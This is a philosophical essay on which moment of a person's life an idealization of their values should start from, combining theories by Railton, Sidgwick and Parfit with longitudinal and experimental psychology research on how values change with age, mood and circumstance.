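# Which moment of a person's life an idealization of their values should start from

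## What idealization is and why it needs a starting moment

In the philosophy of value, to idealize a person is to ask what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had longer to reflect. On many theories, the answer determines, or at least indicates, what is good for that person or what they should value. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the idea, because Mill compared two options by asking which one someone fully acquainted with both would prefer. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, Richard Hare and Peter Railton developed or endorsed similar ideas.

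Idealizing a person's values means working out what they would want if they knew more and reflected further, starting from who they are at some moment. Bricker (1980) observed in *Prudence* that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with their concept of it at another. If such a conflict remains after more knowledge and reflection, the result depends on when in the person's life the idealization starts.

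A time-slice is a person as they are at one time, with the beliefs, desires and moods they have then. Using the term doesn't assume any particular theory of what persons are. An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving someone's information, reasoning or reflection. The starting self is the time-slice, or set of time-slices, to which the procedure is applied, and the idealized self is the hypothetical person who results.

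### Why actual desires are not enough

The simplest desire-based theory equates what is good for a person with what they want. *Internal and external reasons* (Williams 1981) describes a case that shows a problem with this theory. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams, whose subject was reasons for action rather than well-being, thought it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. We can locate the mistake in the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle, which depends on a false belief, or in his belief that the bottle will satisfy his desire for gin, which is not itself based on a mistake.

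Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how hard it is for a desire-based theory of the good to correct only for false beliefs. Cathy would love having a cat but does not want one because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so the theory must also count desires she would have without the error. Dave is lonely and has never thought of keeping a cat. He lacks knowledge rather than holding a false belief, and filling such gaps leads to full information. Someone else may correctly believe that opera would enrich their life but not want to hear it until they have heard some. And a person too shy to enjoy performing might find it immensely rewarding without the shyness.

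By that last step, the procedure is changing the person's character as well as their beliefs. A belief is correct if it is true, but Noggle finds no comparable neutral standard for a correct personality. The same person might want a life of meditation if they became more spiritual, or an MBA if they became more worldly. Noggle also objects to including every personality a person might come to have, because their well-being would then depend on the desires of imaginary people quite unlike them. Desire-based theories were attractive because they based a person's good on that person's own concerns. An idealization therefore has to keep something of the person it started with.

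### Railton's formula and full information

In Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), a person's good is what they would want themselves to want, or to pursue, if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of instrumental rationality (competence in choosing means to one's ends). *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) quotes and reconstructs this account.

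*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) illustrates the idea with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this by introspection, and milk would make him worse. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows this, and would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, whatever he craves.

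The formula has two layers of wanting because an idealized self may want things for itself that are no use to the actual person. Lonnie-Plus presumably wants no more information, since he has it all, but Lonnie could use some. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose idealized self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems; that love has little bearing on what makes a good life for the labourer. The formula therefore treats the idealized self as an advisor. An ideal advisor theory holds that a person's good is what their idealized self would want their actual self to want. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's well-known attack on such theories, puts the idea as a question: what would my fully informed self have me pursue? More recently, Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues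 that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals at once.

Full information means knowledge of every fact relevant to the choice, including what each option would be like to live through. In Shemmer's reconstruction, this requires information about all the lives open to the person, the capacity to understand it, and experience of each of those lives. Rosati and Sobel have both argued that the demand is incoherent, because comparing the experiences would require occupying conflicting points of view at the same time. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, adds that a being with full information would need powers so far beyond the human that it might seem alien to the person it came from. These difficulties are serious, but they arise at whatever age the procedure begins, so they don't help in choosing a starting age.

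### Where the moment enters

A person can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts and instrumental rationality alone. Railton allows that learning facts can change desires, but he says the change may be "merely psychological", something that happens to a person with a given make-up and that logic need not require. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, concludes that what someone would want with all the relevant facts and no instrumental mistakes still depends on their actual psychology. Because a person's psychology can change over time, an idealization has to start from their psychology at a particular moment.

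It helps to write the theory as a function with all its inputs showing:

V(x, p, t, I) = how highly I(pₜ) would rate x, as something for p

Here pₜ is the time-slice of person p at time t, and I(pₜ) is the idealized self that procedure I makes from it. Short statements of the theory mention only p and x, the thing being valued. Railton includes a time in a footnote, where he says that a thing is good for someone at t only if the facts that ground their interest in it exist at t. He then says that the evolution of interests over time raises issues he cannot discuss. Voorhoeve uses the term "preference type" for everything that determines how a person would evaluate their situation after ideally rational, well-informed deliberation. In these terms, starting the idealization in a different year can change the value of x only if the person's preference type has changed in between.

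Idealization involves three choices that are easy to confuse: which self to start from, which procedure improves it, and which part of the life to evaluate. An example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) shows the difference between the self that judges and what it judges. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and in return get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would enjoy the trip enormously now but probably won't at ninety. The day at ninety is what is evaluated, whether the starting self is Erik today or Erik at ninety. A theory that starts from the present self need not neglect old age, since Erik today may care a great deal about how he fares at ninety. A separate literature covers the gap between the time of a desire and the time of its object. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025), for example, discusses when,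 if ever, people benefit from getting what they wanted only after they have stopped wanting it.

Different procedures can give different answers even when they start from the same self. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and frivolity not at all, yet wishes he valued frivolity a little more. That wish is a higher-order desire, meaning a desire about his own desires. A procedure that lets such desires reshape the rest will produce a more relaxed Giang than one that only adds facts, even if both start from him at the same moment. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, includes a reshaping step of this kind. Carlsmith counts the starting state among the details of the procedure, which is fine, but the starting state is harder to overlook when it is treated as a separate input.

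Convergence means that different starting selves, once idealized, have the same values, so that I(pₜ) values what I(pₛ) values for any times t and s. Path dependence means that the result depends on the order or manner of idealizing, even from a single starting self. Carlsmith illustrates path dependence with someone who meets a partner who loves the Stoics and is into crypto, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Meeting someone else would have led to different values. Similarly, the values of an idealized self that reads every book might depend on the order in which it reads them. Railton suggests that one could reach the idealized self by a series of small changes in belief, but this assumes that order does not matter in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

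The young and the old self can fail to converge without any path dependence, if they begin with different ultimate aims and keep them. Order could also matter when age does not, if everyone were won over by whichever book they read last. But if order matters, that is one reason to doubt that the two selves would end up agreeing. A self at 70 has already lived through middle age, in the order it happened, while a self at 20 would have to get the equivalent knowledge from the procedure, in some other order and with a younger person's reactions. Whether idealized selves would in fact agree is disputed.

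### Making value and finding it

How much harm an unstated t does depends on what the idealization is for. Carlsmith defines idealizing subjectivism as the view that a thing is valuable relative to a person "if and only if, and because" they would have certain attitudes towards it after idealization. The word "because" makes this use of idealization constitutive, meaning that the idealized attitudes create the value. Without that word, the definition would also fit someone who thinks that value exists regardless of those attitudes and that well-informed people are good at noticing it. That person's use of idealization is evidential, because it helps them discover what is valuable.

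As Sobel presents his argument, the philosopher David Enoch compares idealizing to servicing a watch. Replacing the batteries makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be right, and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch concludes that constitutive theories have no good motive for idealizing unless they openly revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester clears the person's palate between flavours and varies the order so that the person finds out what each flavour is really like. The tester can do this without having a winner in mind. That seems a good answer to Enoch, but it explains only why the taster needs a clean palate. It gives no reason to test the person's palate at one age, such as seven, rather than another, such as seventy.

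Enoch's watch example also shows why the constitutive use of idealization needs an exact starting point more than the evidential use does. When two watches show different times, at least one is wrong, and their owner can check a third. Someone who uses idealization as evidence is in the same position. If the young and the old self give different advice, the disagreement is a sign of error, and choosing the starting self loosely makes the method somewhat less reliable. On the constitutive view, there is no further fact that either self could have missed. If two starting selves yield different values, there are two standards, and the theory doesn't determine what is good for the person until it specifies a starting time. A vague starting time may be enough when every plausible starting self would give the same verdict.

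Railton's position does not fit neatly on either side. He holds that underlying facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them because of those facts. This moves the source of value from the adviser to the person advised, but the account still depends on a particular time, because those facts include Lonnie's current tastes and his current ability to acquire new ones.

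### Anna at 20, 45 and 70

An example with made-up numbers shows why the starting moment matters. Suppose Anna could lead a life of independence or a life of security. We give her selves at 20, 45 and 70 full information by the same procedure, and ask each to score both lives as wholes. The layout follows a grid of Bykvist's, with a person's attitudes in the rows and the lives those attitudes are about in the columns. Anna's rows stand for ages, whereas Bykvist's stand for different possible lives, within each of which attitudes never change.

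| Starting self | Life of independence | Life of security |
|---|---|---|
| Anna at 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Anna at 45 | 5 | 6 |
| Anna at 70 | 2 | 8 |

At 20 Anna picks independence. At 45 she picks security by one point, and at 70 by six. All three selves have full information, including how frightening an insecure old age can be and what freedom is like when young. The differences reflect fundamental value change, meaning a change in what someone wants for its own sake that learning new facts does not explain. The person, the procedure and the two lives are the same in every row, so only the time makes the difference. Comparing the numbers within a row is enough to show which life that self prefers. Adding or comparing numbers from different rows also requires assuming that a point means the same at 20 as at 70.

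Pettigrew asks whether people should decide by the actual values they hold when they choose, those they hold when the effects arrive, their most enduring ones, or some amalgam. For idealized values, there are four main proposals. The first starts from the present self, so independence is better for Anna if she is choosing at 20 and security is better if she is choosing at 70. The second, a whole-life account, combines the values from all the times in her life. The third lets the self who lives a life, or a period of one, judge it. The fourth starts from the reflectively preferred self, the one whose judgement Anna would choose to follow when she thinks about which of her selves to trust.

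## How much a person's values vary with age, mood and circumstance

These four proposals can give different results only if a person's values change over time. Psychologists have looked for such changes over decades, over weeks and within a single hour. They study the values people actually hold, so their findings don't show whether the changes would still occur if people were better informed.

### Change over years

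Most of the long studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten types of value in a circle so that neighbouring types are compatible and opposite types conflict. Self-direction and stimulation ("openness to change") are opposite security, conformity and tradition ("conservation"). Power and achievement ("self-enhancement") are opposite benevolence and universalism ("self-transcendence"), which are roughly care for the people around us and care for everyone. Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. People typically rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. Researchers then usually subtract the person's average rating from each rating, so that a score shows how important a value is to that person relative to their other values.

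Two common measures of change in values each miss something. A rank-order correlation shows how closely people keep their ranking on a value such as security. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and near 0 if the earlier ranking doesn't help predict the later one, but it misses any change that everyone shares. Average scores reflect shared change, but they can stay the same when half the group comes to care more about power and the other half less.

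Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times between 2008 and 2020. They covered nine of Schwartz's value types, leaving out tradition, and scored them using items from an older questionnaire. The rank-order correlation, averaged over the nine values, was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1 had already happened after one year, so the second figure alone could give an exaggerated impression of how much values change over twelve years.

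They also compared each person with themselves, by correlating the person's own ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median was 0.70. For a quarter of the participants it was below 0.47, which means a fairly thorough reshuffle. Stability was lowest among the youngest:

| Generation | Average age in 2008 | People | Rank-order correlation, 2008–2020 | Average correlation of a person's own rankings |
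|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 21 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Generation X | 37 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Baby boomers | 54 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Silent generation | 68 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The Millennial group is small, and the dip in the oldest group's own rankings may be due to chance. Leijen and colleagues suggest the dip could also reflect greater awareness of death, or cognitive decline that makes some answers less reliable.

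The averages also changed, again mostly among the young. Over the twelve years the Millennials came to care more about security, universalism, benevolence and self-direction, and less about power and stimulation (the wish for an exciting life). This only partly fits Anna's story. Like her, they grew more attached to security, but they also grew more attached to self-direction, which the survey measured with items such as "independent" and "freedom".

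Other studies that followed the same people over time also found that values were fairly stable and changed slowly. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. Their priorities were highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione and colleagues followed about a hundred Italians for eight years from the age of 21 or 22. For three-quarters of them, the correlation between their own rankings in the first and second surveys was above 0.45, and between the second and third it was above 0.61, so their priorities seem to have been becoming more stable.

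The longest records come from two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists, and the other represented the general population. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that in both panels values kept developing through adulthood, though more slowly than before it. An American study, *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, used different scales and found that over three years, people's rank relative to one another was nearly as stable for values as for personality traits, while average materialism and self-interest fell.

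For *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues questioned 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. On average, the students came to place more importance on dominating others and on protecting nature. Three-quarters of them were boys, so the averages may not hold for girls.

No study has yet tracked the same people's values from age 20 to 70, so there is little evidence for claims about whole lives. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that followed adults over time, most of them for three years or less and with samples chosen for convenience.

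### Ageing or generation

It is much easier to survey people of all ages on one day than to follow the same people as they age, and many researchers have done so. Suppose such a survey shows that people of 70 value security more than people of 20. People may come to value security as they age, or people born fifty years earlier may have valued it more all along. The survey alone can't distinguish these explanations, because on any one date a person's age fixes their year of birth. This matters for choosing a starting self because, if people change as they age, Anna at 20 and Anna at 70 may disagree. If the gap is between generations, it reflects a disagreement between Anna and her grandmother and is not evidence that Anna's own values will change.

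*Human Values Across the Lifespan* charts the values of people aged 18 to 75 and shows hedonism falling continuously with age. In Leijen and colleagues' 2008 data, Millennials likewise valued hedonism most and the oldest generation least. But when they followed these people for twelve years, hedonism did not change in any generation. At least in the Netherlands, then, the difference seems to come from when people were born.

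The results for stimulation were different. People's taste for excitement does appear to fade as they age. In the statistical model, Millennials began 0.98 points above the oldest generation, and the gap shrank by 0.054 points a year. At that rate, about two-thirds of it had closed by 2020.

Following the same people separates the effects of age from those of generation, but not from the effects of events during the study. Between 2008 and 2020 the Dutch had a financial crisis, a refugee crisis and a growing fear of terrorism, any of which could make people of all ages care more about security. Young people changed more, which is evidence against a cause that affected everyone equally, although they may simply react more to the same events. Dropout may also have skewed the results, because only 24% of those who answered the values questions in 2008 completed all seven surveys, and they were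 older and slightly better educated than the rest.

### Life events and the people who choose them

Police officers, psychologists and emigrants differ in their values, which may be because their lives changed them, because they chose those lives for values they already had, or both. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, separated the two explanations by measuring people at the start of a transition and again later. If newcomers' values already suit the new setting better than a comparison group's do, that suggests selection, and if their values then move further in that direction, that suggests the setting influenced them.

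Their first group was police trainees in England. In the second week of the course, before any had worked alongside officers, the trainees already valued conformity and power slightly more, and self-direction slightly less, than 912 Britons of the same ages in a national survey, though the survey used a different questionnaire. Nine months later, after the trainees had made arrests and worked in difficult places, none of the three values had changed significantly, but only 39 trainees answered both times, too few to rule out a small effect.

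The second group was 131 psychology students and 65 business students, whom the researchers questioned at the start of each of three university years. From the first month, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism and less about power than the business students did. To check whether a month of lectures could have caused this, the researchers also questioned 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began, and found the same differences. These differences did not grow over the students' studies. However, psychology students who were considering management by their third year had come to value power more. It's impossible to say whether their interest in management caused this change or resulted from it.

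Migration had more effect. The researchers followed 151 Poles in Britain for eighteen months, starting within three months of their arrival. At the start, the migrants already differed from people in Poland on six of the eight values where the researchers expected a difference, including valuing self-direction and stimulation more and tradition and conformity less. Their values as a whole then moved closer to those of the British, with the measure of the overall gap falling from 0.31 to 0.16. Yet self-direction, which started close to the British level, rose well past it. That rise looks more like a response to new freedom than imitation of the British, a possibility the researchers also raise.

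Bardi and colleagues conclude that values shift when many parts of life change at once. A trainee who loves independence can still pursue it at weekends, whereas a migrant has a new job, language, home and circle of friends. An earlier study in *The Structure of Value Change* supports this, since the people whose lives had changed most also showed the most change in values. The migration result is weaker than it looks, though, because 151 of the original 418 migrants remained in the analysis, and the researchers left out those who had gone back to Poland. If people whose values did not adapt were more likely to leave, the measured effect of staying would be too large.

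All three transitions were voluntary. Much of the difference in values between police officers and psychologists existed before their training, so a person's career will often reflect the values they held when they chose it. Illness, bereavement or war may affect values differently, and Bardi and colleagues call for studies of transitions that people did not choose.

### The same question a week later

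Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people's moral judgements stay the same over about a week, which is too short for most people to age noticeably or change their lives. They used six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five people. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. The 288 participants, nearly all British, rated each action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed only the characters' names the second time, to make participants less likely to recall their earlier answers.

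On average, 49% of the ratings changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these moved by three and a half points on average. The share of reversals ranged from 8% for the surgeon to 20% for the gas leak, and 54% of participants reversed at least one rating. The correlation between a dilemma's ratings in the two weeks averaged 0.66.

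Reasoned revision probably doesn't explain most of the changes in people's answers. A week later, 241 of the participants returned for a third round, and those who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds were much more likely to switch on it again. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Participants who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more prone to change. These results don't show where people's views ended up, because the analysis didn't distinguish people who returned to their first answer from people who moved on to a third.

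*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017) is more reassuring. Helzer and colleagues tested how readily 122 adults accepted a harmful act for the sake of a better total outcome, putting five dilemmas to them in two sessions at least eight days apart. They concluded that people were strongly consistent. Their correlation was also 0.66, but it compared each person's average answer over all five dilemmas. When they pooled more judgements in further studies, consistency was nearly perfect.

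The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a person can lean steadily for or against sacrificing one to save several and still waver over a particular case. Pooling many answers lets the wavering cancel out. This suggests that, as a precaution, an idealization procedure should start from a broad set of a person's judgements, collected on more than one day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that the surveys researchers use to give AI systems people's moral preferences almost always ask only once.

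*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren 2020) compared these dilemmas with items from two standard moral questionnaires, and answers to the dilemmas were about as stable on three measures. This suggests that the answers don't vary just because the dilemmas are strange. People might still be steadier about a real decision than about an online survey that pays them a dollar.

### Mood, disgust and hunger

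Mood is an obvious possible explanation for judgements that change from week to week. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed some people a comedy clip and others a neutral documentary, then asked whether it was right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. Those who had watched the comedy were more likely to approve. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list mood among the influences that might explain their own results, along with tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin near the computer. They note that other researchers have looked for several of these effects and not found them.

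Disgust has the largest literature. It suits the purpose because an experimenter can induce it with a foul smell, without changing the moral facts of the case being judged. A series of experiments seemed to show that disgusted people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) gathered every such experiment they could find, published or not, and combined the results of 50 studies. The average effect was very small, at 0.11 standard deviations. Studies with positive results also seemed more likely to have been published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect vanished (−0.01). They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

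The effect had looked strongest when disgust came through taste or smell, so researchers tested that version separately. In the original 2011 study, 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or plain water and then judged six acts, such as shoplifting and a man eating his dead dog. The bitter drink made judgements harsher by more than a full standard deviation, a very large effect for this kind of research. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 samples totalling 1,137 people. The effects were much smaller, some ran in the opposite direction, and none of the combined estimates could be distinguished from zero. In one analysis, people who drank the bitter liquid did judge more harshly than those who drank water. If disgust were responsible, they should also have judged more harshly than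 those who drank fruit punch, but they did not. The claim that conservatives are especially susceptible rested on 19 people in the original study, and the replication did not support it either.

So the best-known evidence that a passing feeling can alter moral judgement has largely failed, though the failure is narrower than it may seem. These experiments compared groups of people, and an average effect near zero is compatible with disgust making some people harsher and others milder. They also used mild and irrelevant feelings, such as disgust from a few sips of a bitter digestive. We can learn little from them about a person in a rage, in severe pain or in love, the states in which someone might sensibly doubt whether to start from themselves as they are.

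The effect is easier to believe for bodily appetites. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Workers who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often than workers who had recently eaten, even when the snack would arrive at a time of day when they could expect to be full. A preference for one snack over another is very different from a guiding principle, but here a person's momentary state affected what they wanted for themselves at another time.

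### Predicting one's own change

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in 2013 that people don't know how much they are likely to change, which would make it hard for them to allow for all this. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences, asking how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than they expected in the future, a pattern they named the end of history illusion.

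Since values settle with age, a 40-year-old who expects their values to change less over the next decade than over the last will often be right. The psychologists allowed for this by comparing the predictions of people at one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same stretch of life. But those are different people, from different generations, and for values the comparison depends on memory. If the older people exaggerate how much they have changed, the younger people's predictions will look too low.

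People's forecasts can also understate how much they expect their values to change. If I'm sure my values will change but don't know in which direction, my best forecast for each of them may be its present level. If I then give those forecasts on a questionnaire, I will appear to expect no change. A better test would record people's predictions and compare them with their values ten years later. Until someone does that, the safer conclusion, drawn from the panels, is that planning a whole life around current priorities is riskier at 21 than at 54.

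### Error, passing states and lasting change

A person may give different answers to the same question at two times for three reasons. The first is measurement error, which occurs when they misread the question, press the wrong number, or pick an answer without having a settled view. The second is a passing state, such as a mood, in which the answer truly reported what mattered to them that day. The third is a lasting change in their values. Measurement error doesn't suggest that the person has two sets of values, and asking more questions will reduce it. Because of passing states, it matters which day an idealization starts from, and because of lasting change, it matters which year.

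Two answers a week apart can't distinguish between the three. Longer records can separate lasting change from the other two, because error and moods disturb every survey about equally, whereas lasting change builds up. In the Dutch panel the rank-order correlation was already down to 0.53 after one year, and the next eleven years lowered it by only another 0.09. If we assume that little lasting change happens in a single year, we can roughly remove the effect of error and passing states by dividing the twelve-year figure by the one-year figure:

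0.44 / 0.53 ≈ 0.83

By this estimate, how people rank relative to one another on a value stays largely the same over eleven years, and most of the apparent instability in the raw figures comes from measurement error or mood. Because the estimate combines all ages, it doesn't show that young people change more. Like any correlation, it also doesn't measure change that everyone shares.

The pattern of the changes is further evidence that some of them are real. In the four studies of *The Structure of Value Change*, when a value became more important to someone, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle tended to rise with it and its opposites tended to fall. Subtracting each person's average produces some of this automatically, since a rise in one score must then be balanced by a fall elsewhere. But neither the subtraction nor random slips would explain why the falls come on the opposite side of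 the circle. A mood might explain it, but Bardi and colleagues report that the pattern was clearer over nine months or more than over three, as we would expect if lasting changes were accumulating.

Error and passing states are much harder to tell apart. To separate them, researchers would have to ask several questions about the same value and record the person's mood, sleep and circumstances on each occasion, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend. Their own data can't show how many of the 14% of reversals came from careless answers and how many from people who really saw the case differently that day.

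Even a lasting change in a questionnaire score may not be a fundamental value change. A woman who rates security higher at 33 than at 21 may have come to want it more for its own sake. Or she may have learned what it is like to lose a job, and now want security for the sake of things she has always cared about. Her score would rise in either case, because the surveys record how important she says security is, not why she wants it.

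## Starting from the person as they are now

The simplest of the four proposals starts the idealization from the values a person has at the moment of asking. In a well-known formula from *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick suggested that a person's future good on the whole is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and adequately imagined those consequences "at the present point of time". The person ranks the consequences by present desires, even if the consequences lie fifty years ahead. Railton's formula also starts from the present person, with the advice coming from a better-informed version of them.

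Derek Parfit applied the pattern to reasons for action in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the deliberative version of his present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what they would want at the time of acting if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit preferred a version in which some desires are irrational however well informed, and he later rejected every theory that derives reasons from desires.

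Others have held the view more firmly. Subjectivists think that a person's reasons ultimately come from what that person wants or cares about, and Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, calls those who count only current desires "currentists". He lists J. L. Mackie, Bernard Williams, Harry Frankfurt, Mark Schroeder and Sharon Street, and thinks that most, if not all, subjectivists were currentists until 2011. He admits that many of them never discuss the matter explicitly, and he counts them as currentists because they write only about the agent's current attitudes. Some of them may therefore have focused on the present without deliberately choosing it over other times.

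### From "mine" to "now"

Parfit argues for taking the present seriously mainly by attacking the self-interest theory, the view that each of us has most reason to do what would make our own life go best as a whole.

1. On the self-interest theory, a benefit gives me a reason to act only if it is a benefit to me, but it makes no difference when in my life I receive it.
2. Some people think that everyone's good gives me equal reason to act. To resist them, the self-interest theorist must claim that a reason can have force for one person and not for another.
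3. If reasons can be relative to the person acting, they can by the same logic be relative to the time of acting. "I" and "now" both mark the position from which someone asks what to do.
4. The self-interest theorist therefore needs a ground for refusing relativity to time that does not also count against relativity to persons.
5. Without such a ground, the theory is an unstable compromise, and we should make reasons relative to both or to neither.

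Sidgwick had seen the difficulty a century earlier. He wrote that if a utilitarian has to explain why I should give up my happiness for someone else's, an egoist has to explain why I should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future.

The argument doesn't by itself favour the present, because a person can also escape the compromise by making reasons relative to neither the person nor the time. Thomas Nagel did so in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He held that people who ignore their own future fail to see the present as one time among others, just as people who ignore everyone else fail to see themselves as one person among others. The argument against the compromise supports the present-aim theory only for someone who already rejects the idea that a stranger's good gives them as much reason to act as their own.

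Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, argues that the missing ground is compensation. I am compensated for an hour at the dentist because I keep my teeth, but I am not compensated for suffering for a stranger unless the stranger returns the favour. Someone who favours the present self can reply that today's self endures the drilling and a later self keeps the teeth, so today's self isn't compensated either. Brink answers that a momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or be compensated. Longer stretches of a life do, but they overlap, so any instant belongs to indefinitely many of them. He compares these stretches to the strands of a rope, and thinks the natural object of concern is the whole rope, which is the whole person.

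That is a good reply to Parfit, but it doesn't settle where an idealization should start. A person has to persist over time to be compensated, but only has to exist at the time to have a desire. And we can't tell whether a later benefit makes up for an earlier sacrifice until we know how to measure both. If Anna gives up her independence at 20 and gets a secure old age, the security easily makes up for the sacrifice by the scores she gives at 70, but falls far short by those she gives at 20. Brink himself presents temporal neutrality, the demand for equal concern for all parts of a life, as a constraint on how goods are distributed, and he leaves open what the goods are. So Anna can care equally about every year of her life and still measure all of them by what she values today.

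### Values that can move the person asking

A simpler argument starts from how people deliberate. At 20, Anna can act only from the concerns she has then. If an adviser tells her to choose security because she will love it at 70, the advice won't motivate her unless it appeals to a concern she already has. Williams thought that a reason must be able to motivate the person at the time of action. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, argues similarly that a value can justify an act only while the person holds it. He argues that demanding more prudence than this allows would disrespect people's present reasons in the present and their future reasons in the future.

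Shemmer's example makes the position attractive. He imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He doesn't think that life is illegitimate, but he can't currently see its appeal. It seems he doesn't have to put in time and effort now to help his future pursuit of money succeed. The fact that the future desires will be his doesn't change this, just as the fact that a birthday ten years from now will be his gives him no reason to celebrate it today.

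The argument from motivation is weaker than it seems. Advice has to be able to motivate the present person, but it doesn't have to be based on their present values. Anna at 20 may want her older self to get whatever that older self wants, in which case the values she will have at 70 motivate her indirectly. The argument also applies better to reasons for action than to a person's good. Railton did think that a person's good has to engage them, at least if they were rational and aware, because otherwise our idea of their good would be alienated. But this condition doesn't specify when the good has to engage the person, and security does engage Anna at 70.

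### The objection from imprudence

Nagel objects that anyone who reasons only from present desires may ignore desires they know they will have. MacIntosh separates three consequences that Nagel found absurd. I could have reason to prepare for something I know I will have reason not to do, such as a summer of sailing when I expect to be tired of boats by May. I could have no reason to prepare for something I know I will want to do, such as speaking Italian next year. And I could have reason to do what I expect to have reason to undo, such as getting a tattoo that I will later pay to remove. Nagel thought that such imprudence is irrational and that excusing it encourages the false belief that one's future self is less real than one's present self.

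Shemmer tells a harsher version, in which he is a young and reckless hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. When warned that a fall could leave him in pain for the rest of his life, cursing the person he was, he replies that he couldn't care less.

Parfit later turned cases of this kind into an argument he considered decisive, which Sobel (2011) examines in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. Parfit argues that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but a person could deliberate ideally and still have no present desire to avoid it. So theories that derive reasons from present desires must be false.

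Idealization removes much of the problem. People who neglect a future pain usually do so because it is, in Sidgwick's phrase, "foreseen but not fore felt", and a fully informed person would know what the pain would be like. A hiker who vividly understood forty years of paralysis would probably fetch the rope. But Sidgwick doubted that full information would solve the problem in every possible case, and Sobel concedes this.

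One subjectivist answer to the remaining cases, Street's, is that someone who truly didn't care about future agony would have no reason to avoid it. On this view, nearly everyone does care about it, if only through a general wish to be well in future, and we generalise from ourselves and wrongly conclude that everyone must have this reason. Shemmer, himself a currentist, thinks this dismisses the problem too quickly, because many of us think we ought to look after our future health even when we currently want to neglect it much more than we want to protect it.

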